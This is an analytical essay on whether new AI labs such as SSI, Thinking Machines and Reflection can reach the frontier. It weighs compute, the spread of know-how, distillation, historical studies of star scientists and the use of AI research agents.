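These dates are judgements based on each lab's money, chips, staff and stated plans. For example, FutureSearch assumes that SSI will need at least one very large training run on its new chips, and then time for leaks or outside experts to confirm the result, while the leaders keep improving. It also assumes that selling products will delay any attempt by Thinking Machines to reach the frontier. That is why SSI has an earlier date than Thinking Machines in the comparison of all the labs, even though SSI has less than a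 third of the compute.

FutureSearch's test is also harder to pass than it seems, because the index lists several versions of the same model with different amounts of reasoning, so one or two companies can fill the top five. A lab could have the third-best model in the world and still fail. A model some months behind the best would be enough for many purposes, and a lab should reach that level well before FutureSearch's dates.

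The two sets of medians differ by almost three years for Reflection and rank the labs differently, so the order means little. FutureSearch's shorter-term forecasts have also changed quickly. In August 2026 it gave SSI a 38% chance of releasing or announcing something that year, and by late November it had lowered that to 3%. It had expected Reflection's main model in January 2027, but Beam came out in October 2026, at the start of the forecast range.

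### Whether the labs are too young to judge

In December 2026 Reflection was 33 months old, SSI 30 and Thinking Machines 22. All three were older than DeepSeek and xAI had been when their models came close to the best. Anthropic took longer. It started in 2021 and overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena about three years later, with Claude 3 Opus. If three years is the standard, Reflection still had a few months left and Thinking Machines more than a year.

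The leaders have also become harder to catch. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Thinking Machines, the best equipped of the three, will have just under a gigawatt of compute at the end of 2028, while OpenAI is building towards ten gigawatts.

But age matters only because of what a lab still lacks. New labs had their leading researchers from the first day. They are still writing training software and learning from failed runs, and they are short of compute while they wait for data centres. If leading researchers were all they needed, at least one of the two labs that have released models should be less than 34 points behind by now. So a few elite researchers and a few billion dollars aren't enough to reach the frontier within two or three years, though Inkling 2 Small suggests they are enough to match DeepSeek.

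These labs may be held back by a shortage of researchers rather than chips, since OpenAI and Meta keep hiring their researchers away. Better evidence should come in 2027 and 2028. If Thinking Machines' models improve sharply when its Nvidia systems arrive, with much the same team, compute was probably holding it back. If they don't, a shortage of people or know-how becomes more likely. SSI would be an even better test, because FutureSearch expects it to hire few senior people while its compute grows tenfold, but it may not publish anything that would let outsiders see the result.

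## How quickly know-how passes from one lab to another

The founders of Thinking Machines and Reflection had built leading models elsewhere, but their new companies have still had to write training software and learn from failed runs. The leading labs did this work years ago. If the know-how they gained spreads slowly, newcomers could fall short of the frontier even with good researchers and plenty of chips.

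In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, says that algorithmic secrets are often a few sentences long, perhaps only one, and that they frequently move between companies when researchers change jobs. Secrets that short should be hard to keep. But developers' records of training runs suggest that much of the work is finding out what has gone wrong, and that ability is harder to pass on.

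### What developers have recorded

Meta trained OPT-175B in late 2021 to match OpenAI's GPT-3, and published the engineers' 114-page logbook of the training run. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) summarise the main problems in *OPT*. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the engineers removed more than 100 machines from service. When the loss, the model's prediction error, rose sharply, they went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. They also tried a different training algorithm, but it soon stopped making progress and they switched back. Lockwood estimates in *OPT-175B* that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

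Yi Tay left Google to co-found the start-up Reka, which rented clusters from several companies. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, Tay calls renting them a lottery because they varied so much. Some failed every few hours, and Reka could rarely tell beforehand which ones would. At Google, somebody once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and it never failed. Tay suspects that Google's hardware team, which he couldn't take with him, deserves much of the credit.

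Tay could take his judgement with him to Reka. A large lab tests its ideas at successive model sizes and keeps the ones that work best. Reka couldn't afford that, so it changed many things at once and relied on instinct. Tay says experience from earlier jobs greatly reduced the number of options worth trying, and that Reka needed very few test runs to arrive at a strong 21-billion-parameter model. By his account, the company matched Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in less than a year. Experience saved Reka compute, though GPT-3.5 was no longer at the frontier by then.

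### A bug that took one extra number to fix

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a problem in the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that the company trained on 384 H100s for nearly a month. After about two days and a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse on tests than its smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same stage. The loss was still falling and the test scores were still rising, so the team noticed the problem only because it had kept intermediate copies of the older model.

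The team had already tested its changes to the model's design and data, so the training software was the remaining possible cause of the poor scores. The new model was too big for one chip, so the software split each layer between two, a method called tensor parallelism. The team trained a small model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. Both chips had been using the same random seed to set their starting weights, so the two halves of the model began with correlated values instead of independent ones. The team fixed this by adding each chip's number to the seed. It found the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores and restarted the run.

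The lost training used roughly 20,000 chip-hours, worth about $40,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. Hugging Face thinks that if the team had carried on, it would probably have ended up with a model no better than the old one at almost twice the cost.

Anyone who reads the guide can now copy the fix, but a newcomer with a different bug would still need an earlier run for comparison and a habit of testing each change separately. Experience with earlier bugs also helps. When SmolLM3's loss looked unusually noisy, the team recognised the pattern from a data-shuffling bug it had seen a few years before.

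In its guide to training models, Hugging Face says that teams learn by doing, and that a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. Learning this way takes compute as well as talent. Hugging Face also says that two or three people with enough chips could probably now pretrain a model like Llama 3, whose paper lists more than 500 contributors. Those contributors did much more than pretraining, but the estimate still suggests that much of what Meta knew in 2024 was public by late 2025.

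### Papers and open models

GPT-3 is the best-studied case of a model's methods spreading. OpenAI published its paper in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but Meta took about two years to complete OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* attributes the delay mainly to the cost of compute, and secondarily to the difficulty of finding people with the right expertise. Most of the ideas became public, so they were not a significant obstacle. DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers, but had lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and that making language models bigger would improve them so predictably.

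Rethink Priorities also estimated that replicating GPT-3 in 2022 with a compute budget of about $2 million would have required talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. With about $10 million, a developer could have afforded more failures, and around four people with two years' experience between them would have been enough. These figures are rough and concern a model that was already two years old, but they suggest that know-how was worth several million dollars of compute at that scale.

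Fixes for training problems also spread through papers. Loss rose late in one of the open project Marin's training runs. *Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* reports that Marin's developers fixed this with z-loss, a small penalty that keeps values in the model's output layer from growing too large. Google had described the same penalty, with the same weight, in its 2022 paper on the PaLM model.

### When a rival shows that something works

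OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024. Although little detail about o1 had been published, DeepSeek previewed R1 ten weeks later and released the full model on 20 January 2025. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called R1 the true replication of o1. Google took six and a half months to reach the top of Epoch AI's capability index with a reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

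Anthropic may have made the fastest copy without releasing it. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and finds the rumour believable. All these intervals start from the day OpenAI revealed o1. OpenAI had probably finished the model some time earlier, so the followers were probably further behind than the dates suggest.

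Meta, by contrast, took 15 months to follow R1 with its own reasoning model, even though DeepSeek had published its method and Meta had reportedly set up special teams to study and copy it (The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models*). Labs evidently differ so much in their ability to copy a method that some can do more with a hint than others can with a full description.

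In a similar case from biology, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in late 2020 but revealed only the outline of its design. Within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard test, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much training compute.

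Followers' overall lag is a rough upper limit on the delay caused by missing know-how, because having fewer chips also slows them down. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months (Epoch AI). Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months (Epoch AI). The true lag may be longer if followers prepare their models for the public tests used to measure it.

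### Researchers who change labs

Part of Mistral's team had just built LLaMA at Meta, so the company had much less to rediscover in the five months before its first model than Meta had when it set out to copy GPT-3. Researchers who switch labs later may teach their new employers less, since more of the basic recipe is now public.

Knowledge also returns to the large labs. After 18 months at Reka, Tay went back to Google DeepMind, having learned how to train models with other companies' chips and software (*Returning to Google DeepMind*). Epoch AI says researchers leave leading labs for poorer ones, such as Mistral, but also move the other way, especially from universities. Rich labs can copy too, since they read academic papers and can study any open model. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that by July 2026, prominent American developers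 were building products on Chinese open models.

### Three routes for a lab with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether a lab with only about a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by inventing new methods, copying existing ones or distilling the leaders' models. A method that helps all labs equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged, so it narrows the gap only to the extent that it helps the lab with less compute more.

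Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs can invent faster than richer ones. Although a shortage of chips encourages efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced several, richer labs can run more experiments, and some innovations help more at larger scale. Richer labs also pay more. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, OpenAI and Anthropic still pay around twice as much. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

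Copying helps followers, but probably not enough for them to catch up. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by other firms working on similar technology raised a firm's own market value by 2% to 3%. This result isn't directly comparable with compute, but a benefit of that size is far too small to cancel out a tenfold disadvantage.

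Distillation looks more promising. DeepSeek used R1's output to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives their scores on AIME and MATH (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
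| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored nearly as well as R1 on MATH, but 22 points lower on GPQA and 24 lower on AIME. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only severalfold on GPQA. Because the saving varies so much between tests, it is a poor guide to general ability.

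Epoch AI therefore looked for evidence across more tasks. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. On some other tests, the small models do quite a bit worse.

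From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a lab's compute go several times further. If the factor were four, a figure invented for illustration, a lab with a tenth of a rival's compute would do as well as one with 40%, which would narrow the gap but not close it. Distilled models may also do well on particular tests and worse elsewhere. A lab that wants broad reasoning ability probably still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation from a rival also stops working if the rival keeps its best models private.

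Overall, Epoch AI thinks these labs probably can't compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could prove it wrong. It considers compute the biggest factor in which labs can compete.

### How much Chinese labs owe to distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

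If each exchange used about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes, those totals come to around 130 billion tokens for MiniMax and 1.5 billion for DeepSeek. DeepSeek needed about 4 billion to distil R1 into the smaller models, so Claude's output could have helped MiniMax a great deal and DeepSeek much less. But DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which may help more per token, and it may have used other companies' models as well.

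In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the agencies' allegations as an attack on China's AI development. A former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime told Chen and Zhang (2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*) that the whole industry uses the technique.

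Toner accepts that Chinese companies distil American models but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She considers several other factors at least as important and calls Chinese researchers "genuinely innovative". Her view fits the evidence better, because the number of exchanges shows that the companies considered distillation worthwhile but doesn't show how good their models would have been without it.

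ByteDance might provide a comparison. In 2023, its founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance is much richer than DeepSeek or Moonshot, so its results would reflect its chips as well as the ban.

### Training data and environments for sale

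An entrant can buy some of what it doesn't know how to make. Suppliers such as Mercor and Surge AI sell expert answers and ratings to several labs, and others sell reinforcement learning environments like those that Meta's engineers build. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. A supplier that learns from one customer which tasks are useful can make better tasks for other customers, so some know-how spreads between labs even when no researchers move.

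Training data can also leak. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, and Toner says much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. But a lab that buys the same tasks as Anthropic still has to work out how to mix them and how long to train on them. The prices also favour companies that already have money.

### What slows the spread

Labs publish less than they used to. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for about nine. In 2022 it gave a 70% chance that the top three developers would become more secretive, and OpenAI did so with GPT-4 the following year. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months, almost as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models.

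Restricting access to models has worked less well so far. Anthropic sells no commercial access to Claude in China, but resellers got around this with networks of fake accounts, including one network with more than 20,000 accounts at a time. A lab could stop distillation completely by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue. The American agencies also suggested making answers to suspected distillers subtly worse without telling them, though this could harm innocent customers too.

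Trade-secret law is most useful when somebody has copied files. In January 2026 a court found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of taking large amounts of confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. Toner describes this as the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Labs also file civil suits. xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025 and sued OpenAI a month later, alleging that former employees had taken its secrets to OpenAI. The law can protect secrets that people have memorised, but it is hard to prove that a researcher avoided a bad idea because a former employer had tried it.

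Employers can use non-compete clauses to delay a researcher's move to a competitor, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has voided most such clauses since 1872. Since 2024 its law has also covered agreements that employees signed elsewhere. A researcher can therefore leave one San Francisco lab and start at another within days.

British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is no broader than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind had used clauses of up to a year for some staff and paid them while they waited. The British government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but left office without passing it into law. A year is longer than Chinese labs have usually taken to catch up, so most of a researcher's specific secrets would be out of date by then. The researcher's judgement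 would still be useful, which may be why rivals are willing to wait.

### Know-how apart from the people who have it

For a developer that only wants to get near the frontier, missing know-how mostly adds delay and expense. DeepSeek matched o1 within months without a stream of hires from OpenAI, and Databricks could afford to learn from its own mistakes. Capable researchers can work out much of what the leaders know if they have enough chips to learn by trial and error. Mistakes cost much more at today's scale, so a lack of know-how hurts labs most when they are also short of compute.

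None of the channels helps a lab much in taking the lead, because papers, copied methods and distillation all pass on what somebody else could already do. To get ahead, a lab has to find something new, which depends on its researchers' judgement and on the compute to test their ideas. At that stage it is hard to tell a shortage of know-how from a shortage of elite researchers.

But some know-how belongs to the organisation. Google kept its reliable clusters and training software when Tay left, and Hugging Face's saved copies of an old model would have exposed the SmolLM3 bug regardless of who was on the team. Assets like these may help explain how OpenAI stayed near the top after losing so many researchers. A new lab can't get them by hiring one or two stars. It has to build them up over several training runs, which takes time, competent engineers and a working cluster.

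## What happened in other fields when leading scientists left or arrived

AI labs tend to gain or lose researchers, chips and managers at the same time, so it is hard to tell from their histories how much each contributed. Some events in other fields separated people from equipment. Governments have expelled scientists while their laboratories stayed open, bombs and fires have destroyed laboratories while their scientists survived, and eminent researchers have died suddenly in mid-career. Economists call these natural experiments because something unrelated to the quality of the research decided who lost what. Studies of how new industries began separate causes less clearly, but they address more directly who can enter a field.

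### German and Austrian universities

In April 1933 Germany's Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect scientists from its universities. During the Second World War, Allied bombing wrecked many university buildings. Both the dismissals and the bombing hit some science departments much harder than others. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used both events to compare departments in Germany and Austria.

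Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output typically varied) in the short run. Losing 10% of its facilities to bombing lowered output by 0.05. Bombed departments had recovered by the early 1960s, but departments that had lost scientists were still doing worse in 1980. Losing star scientists did the most damage, because they had attracted other good scientists.

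This is close to what we would expect from the argument about AI researchers, since money and time could replace the buildings but not the people. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) found a similar pattern in a current war, with data suggesting that Ukrainian research output has fallen mainly because of the loss of people.

But some equipment is very hard to replace. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about a hundred accidents, crimes and natural disasters at research institutions in Europe and North America. They matched each of 244 laboratory heads who had lost equipment or materials with a similar scientist elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% less on average and showed no sign of recovering 20 years later.

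The lasting harm came from losing things the scientists had made themselves. Those who lost only off-the-shelf equipment published less for two years at most. A 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, did about $4 million of damage, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that Waldinger's departments recovered because a university can renovate its buildings and appoint new people, while a single scientist has to start again.

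Chips are generic equipment in this sense, at least for labs that can legally buy them. A lab's training software, selected data and saved copies of old models are more like the genetic strains.

### What collaborators lose when a star dies

The Nazi dismissals often took several scientists from a department at once. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measured the effect of losing just one. From a list of 10,349 elite American life scientists, it identified 112 who had died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. It then followed 5,267 medical school faculty members who had written papers with them, and matched nearly all of these with similar scientists whose own eminent co-author had not died.

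After a star scientist died, their co-authors' output, weighted by how often the journals were cited, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The 5% figure excludes papers written with the star, so the co-authors' other work suffered too. The decline took three to four years to become statistically significant. Co-authors at the star's institution lost no more than those elsewhere, and the star's research funding made little difference. Co-authors lost the most if they worked on topics similar to the star's or if the star had been heavily cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

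The average star had 47 such collaborators, so a 5% fall in their output added up to about as much as two and a half average collaborators would have produced, even excluding the joint papers. An AI lab that counted only a departing researcher's own work would miss this part of the loss.

The main objection is that losing a star can hurt the star's collaborators without hurting science as a whole. *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) describes a later paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen on what happened to whole fields. After a star died, the star's collaborators published far fewer articles, but everyone else published 8% more on average. Many of these other scientists were new to the field, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a living star. If the same happens inside AI companies, losing a dominant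 researcher could sometimes let a lab try ideas that this person would have rejected.

### Star scientists and the first biotechnology firms

The scientists in these studies worked at long-established universities and medical schools, but biotechnology offers a test of whether leading researchers determine where new companies appear. In *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology*, Zucker and Darby (1998) summarise a decade of research on this question, much of it with Marilynn Brewer. Zucker and Brewer defined a star as someone who by 1990 had recorded more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries or written at least 20 articles reporting them. They found 327 stars worldwide.

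In a 1998 study, Zucker, Darby and Brewer tested whether the number of star scientists publishing in an American region predicted how many firms there took up biotechnology, and when. Because good universities or rich investors could also explain such a link, they controlled for leading university departments, federally funded research, venture capital firms, employment and wages. The number of active stars still predicted where and when firms took up biotechnology.

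Later work found that Californian firms near universities with productive stars had more products in development, but only if the firms' own scientists had written papers with those stars. If the discoveries had spread through seminars and gossip, other firms nearby should have benefited too. Nine of the ten most successful new American biotechnology firms had published joint papers with stars by 1985.

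It is hard to tell how much of this the stars caused. Scientists were classed as stars based on work up to 1990, when many of the firms already existed. Zucker and Darby found that scientists published more articles, and more highly cited ones, while they had ties to a firm, so some may have qualified as stars partly because a company had supported them. Promising firms could also have attracted stars, just as AI researchers go to organizations that have the chips they need.

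In Japan, the supply of star scientists had less influence on where firms entered biotechnology. Financial regulations had largely ruled out venture capital and stock market flotations for start-ups, and professors at national universities could not start companies on the side, so existing companies did nearly all the early work. Japanese firms that worked with stars benefited about as much as American ones did, but the scientists needed investors and permission to turn their knowledge into new firms.

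Zucker and Darby also expected the stars' advantage to fade. At first, a breakthrough is hard to learn without working with its discoverers, but eventually any reputable graduate programme teaches it, and the knowledge earns only a normal return. For AI, this suggests that a shortage of people who understand a given method should ease within years. The newest methods always have few experts, so the shortage would make it harder to lead the field than to catch up later.

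### Car and chip companies started by former employees

In the car and semiconductor industries, many founders came from existing firms. *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit* (Klepper, 2007) traces the origins of every firm that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966. *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (Klepper, 2009) compares these 725 firms with 623 makers of integrated circuits. Klepper calls a new firm a spin-off if at least one founder had worked for another firm in the same industry.

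Spin-offs made up 44% of Michigan's car-making entrants (59 firms), but nearly all of the later Detroit-area entrants that became industry leaders. Olds Motor Works, the first car maker in the area, produced more spin-offs than any other company, and three of them became leaders. In Silicon Valley, nearly all the semiconductor firms founded between 1955 and 1986 were spin-offs. Klepper found that better firms produced more spin-offs, and that these spin-offs did better than other entrants.

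Experience at a leading firm therefore seems to have mattered more for reaching the top of the car industry than for entering it. Mistral and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees, fit this pattern, but DeepSeek, which was founded by a hedge fund manager, does not.

Other researchers dispute Klepper's explanation of Detroit. Sandeep Pillai of Bocconi University objects that it relies mainly on how long firms survived and leaves out how many cars they made, so a small company that lasted 20 years can look as successful as a giant. Enrietti and colleagues (2021) found that the basic model does not hold for Turin, the Italian city most like Detroit. Klepper's own results also show that Detroit's firms did well partly because many started large. Experienced founders may have found it easier to raise money, so some of the apparent benefit of experience may have come from capital.

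More experienced people don't necessarily mean more companies. In Klepper's figures, the number of American car makers peaked at 272 in 1909 and had fallen to 9 by 1941, although output had grown enormously. Far more people must have known how to build cars in 1941 than in 1909, so a shortage of them can't explain the fall. The number of frontier AI labs could likewise shrink while the number of capable researchers grows, if the cost of keeping up rises faster than most companies can afford.

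### How far the results apply to AI

University science in the 1930s needed little expensive equipment, and Azoulay and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold in fields that depend more on it. At the AI companies with published estimates, compute accounts for well over half of spending. The historical studies therefore overstate how much researchers matter relative to equipment in AI.

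The formula for research effort gives a rough estimate of the difference. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, a small loss of either input reduces effort in proportion to that input's weight, so Waldinger's four-to-one ratio would correspond to weights of about 80% on people and 20% on facilities. For an AI lab with a weight of two-thirds on compute, losing 10% of its researchers would lower research effort by about 3.5% and losing 10% of its compute would lower it by about 6.8%, the reverse of Waldinger's order. The comparison is loose because Waldinger measured publications and buildings, while the weight for AI comes from budgets, which understate the value of researchers if labs can't hire as many as they want.

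A temporary shortage of equipment is also more dangerous for an AI lab than it was for a university. Waldinger could treat the damage from bombing as temporary because he followed the departments for decades. An AI lab that had too few chips for even two years would fall far behind while its rivals kept building, and might lose the researchers and investors it needed to recover.

However, Azoulay and colleagues found that a star's collaborators took years to feel the full loss, perhaps because they were still using the star's last ideas. Ideas become outdated faster in AI, but xAI released its new base model six months after its last co-founders left, which may have been too soon to show the full effect of losing them.

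The studies of biotechnology, cars and chips are mostly about how firms enter an industry. A biotechnology firm could succeed with one star and one good drug, without being the best at anything else. A frontier AI model has to compete with the leaders on almost everything, which takes more top researchers and far more money. A few star founders would therefore take a company less far at the AI frontier than the histories of new firms suggest. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection all had such founders, and none had caught the leaders by late 2026.

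Waldinger's results and those of Azoulay and colleagues measure the harm to the people a scientist leaves behind. They are a poor guide to how many AI labs can exist because, unlike a scientist who dies, an AI researcher who leaves one lab usually joins another or starts one.

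## Whether AI systems can do the work of the missing researchers

A company that can't hire enough researchers could try using AI agents instead. Agents already write code and run experiments at the leading labs, and anyone with money can pay to use similar ones. If agents could do everything elite researchers do, a shortage of researchers would not limit the number of labs. So far, though, they are much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them.

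### What agents do at OpenAI

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, for every workday its research staff put in, their agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays. The median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. Over 250 working days, that comes to almost $6 million, as much as many elite researchers earn.

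These figures measure effort, not results. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, 3.1 days of agent time don't amount to 3.1 times as much research. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of chips had grown too.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code was the largest category in January and kept growing, while technical help and monitoring of training runs also increased. High-level planning remained a very small share. This measure probably understates planning, because a decision to abandon a line of research fits in one sentence, while new training software takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

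Agents also need help with longer tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the November figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

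### METR's tests of research skills

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives models and skilled people the same tasks. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the people METR tested.

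AI models do worse when judgement matters. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve models' coding because a computer can check the answer at once, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction is a good one. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the weakness may not last.

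The trend in METR's results is more reliable than the exact time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Real work is also harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own staff's tasks. For the length of task that the same models complete 80% of the time, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure works out at about 12 minutes. Some of the failures may be tasks that nobody could have done. The choice of 80% also makes a large difference, since OpenAI's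 agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours. But reliability matters a great deal to a new company, because if its agents fail one task in five, it needs somebody who can identify the failures.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration (reported in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

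An economist would ask whether the extra AI labour soon runs short of chips for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims of a compute bottleneck, though a bottleneck could still appear later. But Anthropic was buying computing capacity extremely fast over the same period, so the doubling doesn't show what more labour can do with a fixed number of chips.

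An incident at OpenAI suggests that chips were still scarce there. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used the freed chips for experiments on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, whereas xAI had left more than half of Colossus idle the year before. The replacement experiments may have been less valuable, so the figures are evidence only that researchers wanted the chips, not of how much the experiments were worth.

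### Why rented labour might help newcomers

Amodei gave one possible exception to his forecast of three or four players, which was AI that can itself build models. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues more generally that AI lets a business "enter a market it could not previously serve profitably". OpenAI, which sells AI labour, was writing about ordinary businesses rather than rival labs, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that wants to build a frontier model.

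A new lab could afford to use AI agents heavily. If it had 50 researchers and each used $7,000 of AI a day, like OpenAI's heavy users, the bill would be about $88 million a year. Reflection pays more than that each month for its cluster. Agents are also good at the engineering work that delays new labs, such as finding faults in training software. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now attend the office hours that some teams set up to help with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

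Agents could also reduce the number of elite researchers each lab needs. If five researchers with agents could do the work Luan would now assign to ten, his 150 people could lead 30 labs instead of 15. This would help newcomers most in getting near the frontier, where they are aiming for a level another lab has already reached. It would help them less in taking the lead, because the leaders' researchers have agents too.

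### Why incumbents might gain more

By contrast, Epoch AI argues that as research turns into "managing an army of Claudes", people with deep research intuition and years of management experience will probably become more productive and better paid. When a researcher directs a hundred agents, a good decision improves the work of all of them, and a poor choice of direction wastes it. On this view, elite researchers become even more expensive, while agents make ordinary engineers easier to replace.

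The leading labs also have better agents than they sell. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that AI companies have stronger unreleased models and run their AI with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders. That figure loosely compares the companies with ordinary users, and a well-funded new lab would be much closer to them. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, likewise argues that early access and large budgets for running agents could widen the leaders' advantage over time.

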